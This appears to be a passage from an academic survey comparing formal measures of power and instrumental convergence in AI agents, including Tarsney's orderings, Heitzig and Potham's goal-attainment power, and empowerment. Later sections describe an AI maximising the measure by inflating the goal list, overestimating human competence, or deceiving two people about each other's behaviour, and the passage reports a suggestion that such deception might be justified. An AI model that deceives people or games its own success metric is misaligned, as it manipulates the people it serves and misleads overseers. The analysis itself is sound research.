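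He also suspects that some of the threats have simple fixes. For example, designers could have an agent estimate the probability that people would judge an action non-catastrophic, and make it ignore actions whose probability is too low. This may not be enough, because an agent can learn a goal that its designers never meant to reward, as the CoinRun agent did. A later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), extends the criticism beyond the theorems and argues that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough for the argument.

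### If desires were random

Gallow grants the defenders' assumption about ignorance and asks what follows from it. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to each way the world might turn out, measuring how well it would satisfy her. The expected number is the same for every world, the actual number is as likely to be above that expected value by any given amount as below it by the same amount, and learning the number for one world gives us no information about the number for another.

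With only two acts, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts do. Biases appear when there are more. If her desires also follow a normal distribution, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. For example, if one act has a certain result, two others each toss a coin between two results, and all five results are different, she chooses the certain act about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%. Averaging two results tends to pull the value of a coin toss towards the middle, so the certain act is more often the best of the three (and more often the worst).

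Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and taking a prize ends the game. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she waits on the first day four times out of five. But this is different from a bias towards survival. Gallow describes a game in which she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives a round, she gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, she is more likely to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way.

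Finally, Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose that if she keeps them she can choose between prizes a and b, and if she changes them she will certainly choose a. She may also care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: a with her desires kept, b with her desires kept, and a with her desires changed. Keeping her desires lets her choose the better of the first two, and if the values of all three are identically distributed, that choice is best two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, which Helena Ward and Jen Semler co-wrote, argues against the related claim that instrumental rationality *requires* an agent to preserve its goals.

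Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, improving technology or enhancing one's own mind. The weak point of this finding is its assumption that Sia's desires about different worlds are independent. Suppose she can change the temperature of a room by one degree up or down, or fetch a machine that changes it by ten degrees instead. She can also leave the temperature alone, so she has three options with or without the machine. If her liking for each temperature is independent of the others, the machine gives her no advantage. But if she wants the room as hot as possible, or as cold as possible, she should fetch it. Under most goals that people can describe, similar worlds have similar value, and some of these goals favour going as far as possible in one direction. For goals like these, resources are useful even when they don't add to the number of options. However, this reply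 to Gallow requires an assumption about what AI systems will want.

### More resources than what?

Bostrom argues that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources would promote almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what "promote" means. A natural answer is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline would. Sharadin uses a specific alternative as the baseline for each action. If the baseline were always doing nothing, then doing nothing could never promote a goal, although it is sometimes the only thing that works.

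The argument is then much weaker. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* does promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent faces that choice, and we could prevent that by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount. It would be more worrying if agents had reason to acquire extreme resources *rather than moderate ones*, but many goals don't give them one. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

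Sharadin considers the reply that most of the goals a superintelligent agent would actually have require extreme resources. He sees no reason to believe this, and anyone who makes this reply can no longer claim to argue without knowing the agent's goals. A better reply is that success is rarely certain, so extra resources might still make it slightly more likely. With a million dollars, for example, one could pay someone to keep the shop open. But this would give the agent only a weak reason to acquire the extra resources, and the trouble of getting a million dollars would easily outweigh it.

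### Comparing sets of lotteries

Tarsney tries to state what is right about instrumental convergence without assuming discounted rewards or independent desires. To compare power, he treats a decision tree as the set of lotteries available in it. The agent may randomize between strategies, so the set also contains mixtures of these lotteries. In Room C, the set contains one lottery, outcome 1 for certain. In Room A, it contains outcome 1 for certain, outcome 2 for certain, and every mixture of the two. In Room B, it contains the room's two coin tosses and every mixture of them.

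A *random agent* maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utility function is drawn from a probability distribution that meets three conditions. Permuting the utilities of the outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, every region of possible utility functions has nonzero probability, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. An ordering of situations is *weakly* convergent if every random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if every random agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if every random agent chooses it with probability 1.

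Tarsney then defines four ways for a situation X to give more power than a situation Y:

| Ordering | X gives more power than Y if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | every lottery that Y offers lies in the interior of X's set | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | the condition for inclusion holds after we relabel Y's outcomes in some way | Weak |
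| Permuted interiority | the condition for interiority holds after we relabel Y's outcomes in some way | Strict |

A lottery lies in the *interior* of a set if it gives every outcome a positive probability and the agent could move a little probability from any outcome to any other and still be inside the set. Inclusion alone guarantees only that the agent does no worse, but interiority guarantees a strict preference, because an agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes can always gain by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

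Room A ranks above Room C by inclusion. If a random agent never values two outcomes equally, it prefers outcome 2 to outcome 1 half the time, and then it chooses Room A. Otherwise it is indifferent between the rooms and picks one at random, so overall it chooses Room A with probability 3/4. Permuted inclusion also ranks Room A above Room C, but neither version of interiority does, because the occupant of Room A can't give any probability to outcomes 3 and 4.

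None of the four orderings ranks Room B against Room A or Room C. Its occupant can make all four outcomes equally likely, which is impossible in A and C under any labelling. But she can't make any outcome certain, which she could do in A or C. Room B's set has an empty interior, as do the other two.

A random agent is still more likely to choose Room B than Room C. Room C is better only for an agent that prefers outcome 1 both to outcome 2 and to the coin toss between 3 and 4. Swapping that agent's utilities for outcomes 1 and 2 makes Room B better. Some other agents prefer the toss to both outcomes 1 and 2, and for them Room B is better before and after the swap. The earlier count of arrangements shows that a random agent is also more likely to choose Room A than Room B. Tarsney acknowledges that weaker orderings than his four can also be strictly convergent, and one would be useful for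 these rooms.

Permuted inclusion is only weakly convergent, as another example shows. One path leads to a single lottery, with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. The other offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the single lottery into the first of these, so the path with the choice gives more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 takes the single lottery, and an agent with the opposite preference takes the other path. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so it is equally likely to take either path, despite the extra option on one of them.

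### Whether power is useful by definition

These results may seem to follow too easily from the definition of power. Carlsmith himself wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". Gallow replies that if power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without giving anything up, then it is useful, but only in the way that free birthday candles are useful, which doesn't lead us to expect superintelligent machines to hoard candles.

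Tarsney answers that his orderings don't mention the agent's ends, and that they have implications even when gaining power has a downside. Whatever its utility function, an agent that would gain power in the sense of interiority will accept a small enough risk to get it. The orderings also cover some of the traditional examples. A dead agent can bring about only one lottery, and if it could have got the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, then survival is at least as good by inclusion. Free information can't remove a lottery, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. Money and energy are harder to cover, since they would have to help with every end.

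Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority rarely hold exactly in practice, because most choices close off something. Gallow's way of describing outcomes makes this problem worse. Gallow argues that a realistic model should let an agent care about how it reaches a result. An agent calculating the digits of π, for example, might not want to take time off to seize power. If we describe the outcomes in the rooms this finely, "outcome 1 in Room C" is no longer available in Room A, so A doesn't beat C by inclusion, though it still does by permuted inclusion. A random agent without ties now chooses Room A two times out of three instead of three out of four, because Room A offers two of the three possible outcomes. With outcomes this fine, inclusion and interiority never rank two different choices unless relabelling is allowed, so Tarsney's case depends on the two orderings that allow it.

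### Why no ordering ranks every situation

Tarsney proves that if there are at least three outcomes, no convergent formula ranks every pair of situations. Consider two more rooms, each with the same n possible outcomes. In the *veto room*, the occupant rules out one outcome, and the others become equally likely. In the *boost room*, she picks one outcome and gets it with probability 3/(n + 2), while each of the others has probability 1/(n + 2). An easy-to-please agent values every outcome at 1 except a single bad one, which it values at 0. A hard-to-please agent values every outcome at 0 except a single good one, which it values at 1.

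| Agent | Veto room | Boost room | With four outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | (n + 1)/(n + 2) | 1 against 5/6 |
| Hard to please | 1/(n − 1) | 3/(n + 2) | 1/3 against 1/2 |

The easy agent vetoes the bad outcome and is certain to be satisfied, whereas the boost room would leave a small chance of the bad outcome. The hard agent does better in the boost room, because 3/(n + 2) is greater than 1/(n − 1) whenever n is at least 3.

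A distribution that produces only easy agents is symmetric if each outcome is equally likely to be the bad one, but it breaks the rule that every region of utility functions must have some probability. Mixing in a tiny probability of every other kind of agent fixes this, and the resulting random agent almost always chooses the veto room. If we start from hard agents instead, it almost always chooses the boost room. A complete ordering must rank one of the rooms at least as high as the other. Whichever room that is, one of these random agents is more likely to choose the other one. So no complete ordering is even weakly convergent.

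Tarsney mentions one natural candidate for a complete measure, which is the highest probability the agent could give an event (a set of outcomes), averaged over all events. With four outcomes, the veto room and the boost room both score 31/48, or about 0.65. The tie looks reasonable as a judgement about power, but it doesn't show that one population of agents would nearly always choose one room and another population the other. A measure may still be useful for comparing how much people can do, but predicting what unknown agents will choose requires knowing something about where their goals come from.

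### Absolute power

The proof works because each room offers something that the other lacks. *Absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain, includes every lottery, so every agent in this framework likes it at least as much as any other situation. It beats the boost room by interiority, and both the easy and the hard agent would take risks to get it. If failure meant getting their worst outcome for certain, the easy agent would accept a risk of failure of up to 1/6 to leave the boost room with four outcomes, and the hard agent up to 1/2. Absolute power doesn't beat the veto room by interiority, because the easy agent is already certain to be satisfied there and has nothing to gain.

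Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is almost as good because expected utility changes smoothly with the probabilities of outcomes. Suppose an agent can give any outcome a probability of 99%, with the remaining 1% spread evenly over the other three. The hard agent's expected utility is then 0.99 and the easy agent's is about 0.997, both higher than in the boost room. Compared with the veto room, the hard agent gains a great deal and the easy agent loses about 0.003. Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless they can already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in trying to get it.

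Whether this supports premise 4 depends on the world AI systems will act in. If one of them has a good chance of gaining control over almost everything, the incompleteness of the orderings matters little. If many AI systems, companies and governments limit each other's power, trying to gain more will usually be risky and will close off other options, such as a quiet life. Instrumental convergence may then be of little help in predicting what an AI system will do. An aversion to seeking power would also weaken the prediction that a system will seek it, and Tarsney leaves open whether real systems will have this aversion.

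### Testing trained models

To test whether trained models seek more power than they need, an experiment must give a model a task it can finish with few resources or permissions, and an opportunity to take more. Song and colleagues' 2025 experiment with a shop's administration site doesn't do this, because GPT-4o couldn't do its task without the access it gained.

Even a well-designed experiment would not test the theorems about random goals, which concern how many goals favour power. A model's behaviour also depends on the training, instructions and tools that its developers choose. A model that takes unnecessary permissions might have copied the habit from people, or might expect the permissions to be useful later in the task. A model that takes only what it needs might have learned restraint in training. Such experiments bear more directly on premise 4, and on Krakovna and Kramar's assumption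 that a trained agent's goal is a random draw from those that fit its training. To test that assumption, researchers would need to train many models in the same way and compare what they do in situations their training never covered.

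## Goal-attainment power: how many goals a person could actually reach

People forget things, misread labels and misjudge what others will do, so they cannot be assumed to follow an optimal policy. Heitzig and Potham therefore ask how likely a fallible person would be to reach each of many goals if she tried, and they combine these probabilities into one number. This number measures human power, which they want AI systems to protect and increase. In 2025 they called the measure ICCEA power, for "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" power. In August 2026 they revised it, derived the formula from axioms and renamed it individual power. Here, "goal-attainment power" refers to both versions.

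### The probability of reaching a goal

Goals are again sets of states. "Have a trade", for example, could be the set of states in which Ana is an electrician, a plumber or a carpenter. She either reaches a goal or doesn't, so nobody gets a higher score by wanting things more intensely. The AI system doesn't try to guess which goal she has. Heitzig and Potham consider such guesses unreliable, because preferences change and behaviour doesn't fully reveal them.

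The *attainment probability* C(s, g) is the chance that she would reach goal g from state s if she pursued it, reduced for delay. The 2026 version defines it by a recursion:

$$C(s,g)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g\\ 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is final and not in } g\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C(s',g)\right] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here s′ is the next state if she pursues g the way a model of her behaviour predicts. A computer can start from the final states and work backwards.

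Suppose three in four school-leavers who want to be electricians enrol in time, and the rest stay in the café for good. Suppose also that four in five trainees pass. With γ = 0.9, Ana's attainment probability for "electrician" is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 once she is in training, and 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.72 = 0.486 from her present state.

The optimal value for a reward of 1 in every year as an electrician would be 6.48. This is higher than the attainment probability because it assumes she makes the best choices, and so is certain to enrol, rather than the choices she would probably make, and because it adds up all her years in the job instead of stopping at the first arrival. The calculation also depends on the AI system's behaviour, which, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, stays the same for every goal because the system doesn't know which one she holds.

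Some goals concern a whole course of events, such as never entering a certain room. You can't tell from a single state whether a person has met such a goal, unless the modeller has each state include a record of everything that led up to it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include such goals by defining a goal as a set of histories.

### From many goals to one number

Goal-attainment power raises each attainment probability to an exponent ζ (zeta), adds up the results and takes the base-2 logarithm:

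$$I(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The 2026 version derives this formula from axioms. Apart from two routine ones (small changes in probability have small effects, and a higher probability is always better), they are:

| Axiom | What it requires | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | Swapping the labels of two goals changes nothing | The same function f applies to every goal |
| Independence | A goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which one ranks higher | The score depends on the sum of f(C) over all goals |
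| Indifference to unreachable goals | Adding a goal she can't reach changes nothing | f(0) = 0, and f doesn't depend on the number of goals |
| Preference for reliability | Shifting probability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | f curves upwards |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying every attainment probability by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged | f(x) = x^ζ, with ζ above 1 |
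| Additivity | Her powers in two unconnected games add up | A logarithm of the sum |

Because of the preference for reliability, chances of 80% and 20% of reaching two goals count for more than two chances of 50%. With an exponent of 2, the sums are 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

Delay invariance leaves three possible forms for f: a positive power of x, a negative power of x with a minus sign in front, or a logarithm. The last two are undefined at x = 0, which is the value for every unreachable goal, so f must be a positive power. Since f must curve upwards, the exponent must be above 1.

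To see why the definition uses a logarithm, suppose the occupant of Room A also chooses one of four shirts. Her goals are now pairs such as "outcome 1 and the blue shirt", and the probability of reaching a pair is the product of the separate probabilities. The sum over all pairs is therefore the product of the separate sums, 2 × 4 = 8. Only a logarithm turns this product into a sum, so that 1 bit from the room and 2 bits from the shirts add up to 3 bits.

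The axioms require only that the exponent be above 1, and the logarithm's base of 2 just sets the unit. Similar axioms for the attainment probability allow some increasing function of an average over next states, and the recursion uses a plain average because it is the simplest form allowed. The 2025 version had less justification for its formula. Heitzig and Potham chose its exponent form so that an AI system's decisions wouldn't change if some new uncertainty reduced all attainment probabilities by the same factor. They called their choice of the logarithm "somewhat arbitrary", since the system applies a further function when it combines several people's scores.

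### Scoring the three rooms

This example treats each single outcome as a goal and ignores discounting and the state before the button press. In Room A, a person can reach either of two goals with certainty, so the room scores log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. In Room B, a person can reach any one of four goals with probability 1/2, so the room scores log₂(4 × 2^−ζ) = 2 − ζ bits. In Room C, a person can reach only one goal, with certainty, so the room scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

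| Exponent | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 1.5 | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 3 | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |

An exponent of 2 turns the probability of success into the probability of succeeding twice in two independent attempts. If the occupant receives one of the four goals at random, she would reach it in both attempts with probability 1/2 in Room A and 1/4 in Rooms B and C. Adding log₂ 4 to the logarithms of these probabilities gives the scores in the table. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generalize this reading, with C^ζ as the probability of an abstract "success" and the score as a measure of how credible success is when every goal is equally likely.

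With an exponent of 2, Room B scores no better than Room C, although its occupant has a real choice between two coin tosses. The measure can also rank a guess below having no choice. Without labels on its buttons, Room A gives an even chance of each of two outcomes and scores log₂(1/4 + 1/4) = −1 bit. An AI system that couldn't restore the labels could raise the score by removing one button. Heitzig and Potham describe a similar case, in which performing a task unasked scores higher than leaving a person to guess which of two buttons requests it. The person has no control in either case, so the difference reflects how predictable her situation is, not what she can do.

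The argument for an exponent of 2 also treats pure chance as worse than having no influence over a fixed result. Suppose exactly one of k goals will come about. With exponent ζ, full control scores log₂ k, a fixed result scores 0 and pure chance scores (1 − ζ) log₂ k. The score for pure chance is the negative of the score for full control only when ζ = 2. This symmetry is attractive if full control means that the person has all the power and pure chance means that nature has it. But the symmetry is only a reason of tidiness, and it doesn't establish how people weigh reliability against the range of goals they can reach.

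### A model of fallible people

Like Turner's variant of POWER for imperfect agents, the attainment probability requires a model of what the person would do for each goal. The 2026 version accepts any such model. The 2025 version contains a specific one, in which she acts out of habit with probability ν (nu) and otherwise makes a noisy choice:

$$\Pr(a)=\nu\,\pi^0(a)+(1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

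Here π⁰ describes her habits, and Q(a) is her estimate of how likely she is to reach the goal after action a. The number β (beta) measures how strongly these estimates affect her choice. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the action she thinks best.

With β = 3 and no habits, the occupant of Room A presses the correct button 95% of the time, and the room's score falls from 1 bit to 0.86. If she also presses the first button out of habit one time in five, she reaches outcome 1 with probability 0.96 when she wants it, but outcome 2 with probability only 0.76. The score then falls to 0.59 bits.

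Her estimates also depend on what she expects other people to do. In the model, her beliefs about this are fixed and may be wrong. Social norms shape both these beliefs and her habits. Suppose two cars meet on a road with no norm for which side to drive on. If both drivers pick a side at random, they collide half the time. When every goal requires getting past the other car, this halves all the attainment probabilities, which reduces each driver's power by 2 bits at an exponent of 2. A norm of keeping right prevents these collisions and restores the original probabilities.

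The 2025 model deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that the person expects the AI system to take whichever action is worst for her goal, unless it has committed not to. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the system a reason to make commitments, such as labelling its buttons truthfully. The assumption affects only the prediction of what she will do. To calculate her power, the system uses its own estimate of her chances, based on what it actually plans to do and what it expects other people to do, averaged over the goals those people might have.

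### The best size for a menu

Noisy choice also limits how many options are worth having. Suppose a menu has k options, each of which leads to a different goal, and the person has no habits. The right option has Q = 1 and the others have Q = 0, so she picks the right one with probability

$$p=\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+k-1}$$

Her power is log₂(k·p^ζ). Adding options increases k but lowers p. The derivative with respect to k is zero when 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), and solving for k gives the best menu size:

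$$k^*=\frac{e^{\beta}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

With β = 3 and ζ = 2 this is about 19 options:

| Options | Chance of picking the right one | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.86 bits |
| 6 | 80% | 1.94 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.08 bits |
| 200 | 9% | 0.75 bits |

An empowerment-maximising system has no reason to stop, since k options with different certain results always give log₂ k bits.

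With an exponent of 2, doubling the number of goals makes up for a drop in reliability from 100% to 71%. The best menu can therefore be a large one, even though she picks wrongly from it almost half the time. With an exponent of 3, the best menu has about 10 options, and she picks correctly 69% of the time.

The result is even more sensitive to β. Heitzig and Potham suggest values between about 3 and 7, assuming that people err between 5% and 0.1% of the time. With an exponent of 2, the best menu over this range has between 19 and about 1,100 options.

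The derivation also assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, so each new one adds the same risk of a mistake. At β = 3, the 24 jams in Iyengar and Lepper's large display would score 2.38 bits and the 6 in the small one 1.94, so the large display scores higher even though fewer people bought from it. The model allows β to vary between situations, so a modeller could use a lower value where options are hard to compare. An AI system could then raise someone's power by sorting the options or explaining the differences. Shoppers who don't know what they want fit the model less well, because it always assumes that a person is pursuing a definite goal.

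### How the 2025 version differs

The 2025 recursion adds 1 whenever the person is in a goal state, even if she has been in one before. To keep the total from exceeding 1, Heitzig and Potham require that no state in a goal can lead to another state in the same goal. "Be an electrician" would break this rule, because Ana could be one for years, but "be an electrician at thirty" would satisfy it. The 2026 recursion stops at the first arrival, so any set of states can be a goal. The 2025 version also starts discounting one step later, which would raise Ana's attainment probability from 0.486 to 0.54.

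Both versions require a list of goals broad enough that a person always reaches at least one, since the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. In the 2025 version, every possible course of events must satisfy some goal. In the 2026 version, every state must belong to a goal, so the present state always counts as a goal already reached and power is never negative. Counting the present state adds 1 to each room's sum. With an exponent of 2 and no discounting, Room A then scores log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and Rooms B and C score 1 bit each. The order is the same, but Room C now scores 1 bit even though it offers no choice. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement and allow γ = 1, which matches how the rooms were scored above.

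The 2025 equations also apply to worlds in which people can return to earlier states, but there they may have more than one solution. If a person expects to make careless choices later, she sees little to gain from a good choice now, so she chooses carelessly, and the expectation comes true. A more optimistic expectation can also be self-fulfilling. The same description of a person can therefore yield two or three different levels of power, and the equations don't determine which is right. The 2026 version avoids this by assuming that the world never returns to an earlier state.

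### Who chooses the goals

 The score depends heavily on the list of goals, or *goal family*. With an exponent of 2, the rooms score as follows under four different families:

| Goals | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each single outcome | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| "Odd" and "even" | 1 bit | −1 bit | 0 bits |
| "1 or 2" and "3 or 4" | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| All 15 possible sets of outcomes | 3.58 bits | 3.17 bits | 3 bits |

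Room B can come first, last or in between, much as its empowerment depended on the choice of sensor.

Neutrality and independence also bring back the problem of near-duplicates. If "red bus" and "blue bus" are separate goals, a second bus adds as much power as a train would. Heitzig and Potham mention weighting goals by plausibility, but this abandons neutrality and requires someone to judge how plausible each goal is.

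The 2026 version suggests making every state in the model a goal, so that the modeller does not have to choose the goals. This also speeds up the calculation, because the computer does not have to go through a separate list. However, the score then depends on how finely the model divides the world, which is why the 2025 version rejected single states as goals. Suppose a lamp in Room C glows red or green at random. If the model leaves out the lamp, the room scores 0. If it treats "outcome 1 in red light" and "outcome 1 in green light" as different states, the occupant has an even chance of each and the room scores −1 bit, although nothing she cares about has changed.

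An AI system that maximises the score could exploit these weaknesses. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that such a system can manipulate the choice of goal family. If it can influence the list, it could, for example, split "be on the train" into ten goals, one for each seat, and gain up to 3.3 bits without helping the passenger. Fixing the list in advance prevents this, but the system still has an incentive to favour whatever the list describes in most detail. If the goals specify a lamp's brightness on a scale of 1,000 levels, giving someone precise control of the lamp adds about 10 bits, while unlocking a door that doubles the number of places she can reach adds 1 bit.

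### When the model of the person is wrong

Errors in the model of human behaviour can be just as serious. Suppose an AI system assumes a β of 7 when the person's true value is 3. With an exponent of 2, it offers her about 1,100 options and calculates that she has 8.1 bits of power. But she actually picks the right option less than 2% of the time and has about −1.5 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say that their own results apply to a real person only as far as the model of her is accurate.

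Such errors may be systematic. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models, leading to wishful thinking, especially about human behaviour. A system that overestimates how well people cope would report that they have high power without having to help them. Guarding against this would require training and testing the world model separately from the system rewarded for high scores.

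Even an accurate model can reward manipulation. In an example from the 2025 supplement, two people each have one goal and choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each reaches her goal with probability 3/4. If only one cooperates, her chance is 1/3 and the other person is certain to succeed. If neither cooperates, each has a chance of 1/6. Each person therefore does better by cooperating only if the other doesn't. When both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other doesn't, so their chances are 1/3 and 1.

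Now suppose the AI system can make each of them falsely believe that the other won't cooperate. Both then cooperate, and each has a chance of 3/4. With an exponent of 2, their scores change from −3.2 and 0 bits to −0.8 bits each, which ranks higher under the system's objective because it favours equality. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better joint result might justify the deception. The measure counts the deception as a gain in both people's power, although Lukes would probably call it an exercise of power over them.

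They also propose to remedy this by penalising the system for any gap between what people expect each other to do and what the model predicts they will do. This would discourage lies about other people's behaviour but wouldn't cover false beliefs about anything else.

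## Where the definitions disagree

The main definitions give the three rooms the following scores.

| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of possible outcomes | 2 | 4 | 1 | B, A, C |
| Kreps's average, all-or-nothing tastes | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | A and B tie, then C |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | A and B tie, then C |
| POWER, independent uniform rewards | 2/3 | 37/60 | 1/2 | A, B, C |
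| Goal-attainment power, exponent 2 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits | A, then B and C tie |
| Tarsney's orderings | above C | unranked | below A | only A and C comparable |

All of them rank Room A above Room C. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, gives a general reason. Each starting point has a list of all the ways an agent could divide its discounted time among states and actions. If one starting point's list contains everything on another's, the agent can do at least as well from the first, whatever it wants. Any measure that never falls when the list grows will then rank the first at least as high as the second. Such measures can contradict each other only when neither list contains the other. This is true of Rooms A and B, since nobody in Room A can get outcome 3 and nobody in Room B can be sure of outcome 1. The rule covers POWER and empowerment, but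 not formulas that model a fallible person, because an extra option can make her do worse.

Room B ranks first only when we count possible outcomes, because the count includes outcomes decided by the coin. Empowerment excludes the coin's contribution, but a coin toss doesn't lower empowerment if the result still shows which button was pressed, so the two rooms tie.

Kreps's average and POWER are the same calculation here, applied to different goals. All-or-nothing tastes produce a tie between the rooms. Graded rewards put Room A ahead because they also give value to a second-best outcome. If the best outcome isn't available, the occupant of Room A can have the second-best for certain, whereas in Room B she can only toss a coin for it.

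With an exponent of 1, goal-attainment power would be Kreps's average on another scale. Multiplying that average by the number of goals, four, and taking the base-2 logarithm would give the rooms scores of 1, 1 and 0 bits. Goal-attainment power therefore gives A and B different scores only because its exponent is not 1.

A maze can show the effect of the horizon, which the rooms can't. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, calculated POWER for agents in grid mazes. Two junctions in one maze offer equally many immediate moves, but the farthest cell is at most 7 steps from the central junction and at least 10 from the other. A short-sighted agent has about the same POWER at both junctions, while a far-sighted agent has more at the central one.

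Oberman also criticises POWER for mixing control with luck, since a state that gives an agent a lot of reward whatever it does has high POWER. Room C is a mild example, with a score of 1/2 although its occupant decides nothing. When rewards are independent and uniform, we can correct for this by subtracting 1/2, which is what someone pressing buttons at random can expect in every room. That leaves 1/6, 7/60 and 0. Goal-attainment power has a similar problem when goals overlap. If all 15 sets of outcomes count as goals, Room C scores 3 bits, all of them from the eight sets that contain outcome 1, which its occupant gets anyway. Empowerment passes Oberman's test for luck, but he objects that a loss in bits of empowerment doesn't measure how much less a person can attain by her own standards.

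### Regrouping the goals

Suppose outcomes 1 and 2 are seats on a northbound train, and outcomes 3 and 4 are seats on a southbound one. The occupant of Room A is going north and can choose her seat, while the occupant of Room B can choose her direction but not her seat. If each seat is a separate goal, Room A scores 1 bit and Room B scores 0, as in the table.

If the goals are instead "1 or 2" and "3 or 4", only the direction matters. She can reach only one of these goals in Room A but either of them in Room B, so the scores become 0 bits and 1 bit. This reverses the ranking, although the rooms have not changed.

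The empowerment ranking reverses in the same way if the sensor registers only the train. The POWER ranking reverses if the two seats on a train always have the same reward. Room A then has a POWER of 1/2, because its buttons are worth the same, and Room B has a POWER of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two independent draws. The ranking can reverse even if the seats' rewards are only sometimes equal. Suppose that with probability q the two seats on each train have equal rewards, and that otherwise all four rewards are independent. Room A's POWER is then 2/3 − q/6 and Room B's is 37/60 + q/20, so Room B's is higher when q exceeds 3/13, or about 23%.

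With the four seats and the two trains as goals, and an exponent of 2, the rooms tie. The sum is 2 + 1 = 3 for Room A and 4 × ¼ + 2 = 3 for Room B, so both score 1.58 bits. Room A scores higher if outcomes 1 and 3 are window seats and the modeller adds "a window seat" as a seventh goal. Direction obviously matters more to most travellers, but that judgement comes from knowing what trains are for, which the formulas don't include. This illustrates Tarsney's point that some options can't be ranked by power until we know something about the agent's goals.

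### Control over the path

Turner and colleagues give two kinds of case in which they think empowerment mismeasures power and POWER doesn't. Their examples are abstract diagrams, but examples about a courier and a restaurant menu can have the same structure.

The courier travels from a depot to either of two towns and must then come back. After an odd number of journeys she can be in either town, so her empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number she is at the depot, so her empowerment is 0. Her empowerment keeps alternating as the horizon gets longer, but her POWER approaches a limit as the discount factor approaches 1. With independent uniform rewards, that limit is 7/12, because she spends half her time in the better of the two towns (average reward 2/3) and half at the depot (average reward 1/2).

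Two restaurants each serve soup or salad as a starter and fish or steak as a main course. The first always serves fish after soup and steak after salad, while the second lets diners combine the courses freely. Both have two possible dishes at each course, so empowerment is 1 bit in both, whether it is measured one or two courses ahead. But a diner can have soup and then steak only in the second restaurant. If she values each dish independently at a random number from 0 to 1, her best meal is worth 37/30 on average in the first restaurant and 4/3 in the second.

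Turner and colleagues suggest a possible repair: measure how much information the agent's actions can convey through the whole sequence of states, using *stationary* policies, which always make the same choice in the same state. Free combination then allows four sequences (2 bits), and the fixed menu allows two (1 bit). The courier gets 1 bit at every horizon from the first journey on, because each policy always sends her to the same town. Without the restriction to stationary policies, her score would grow by 1 bit with every round trip.

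Like empowerment, goal-attainment power doesn't distinguish the two restaurants if each dish is a goal, because a diner can get any of the four dishes for certain in both. It distinguishes them only if the modeller includes goals such as "soup, then steak".

### How goal-attainment power and empowerment are related

In November 2026 Ruiz-Serra and colleagues linked the two measures through a third quantity, *goal revelation*. Imagine an observer who knows the N goals a person might have, considers them equally likely, and then watches everything that happens. Goal revelation is the average number of bits this observer learns about which goal she was pursuing. It can't exceed log₂ N. They proved that

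$$B(s)\;\le\;\text{Rev}(s)\;\le\;\mathfrak{E}(s)$$

where Rev is goal revelation and 𝔈 is empowerment, in the version that covers whole sequences of states and lets her react along the way. B is a floor that depends only on N and her goal-attainment power I(s). With c = 2^I(s)/N, and h(c) for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability c,

$$B(s)=\log_2 N-h(c)-(1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

if c is at least 1/N, and B is 0 otherwise. When the exponent is 1 and there is no discounting, c is her average chance of success over all the goals.

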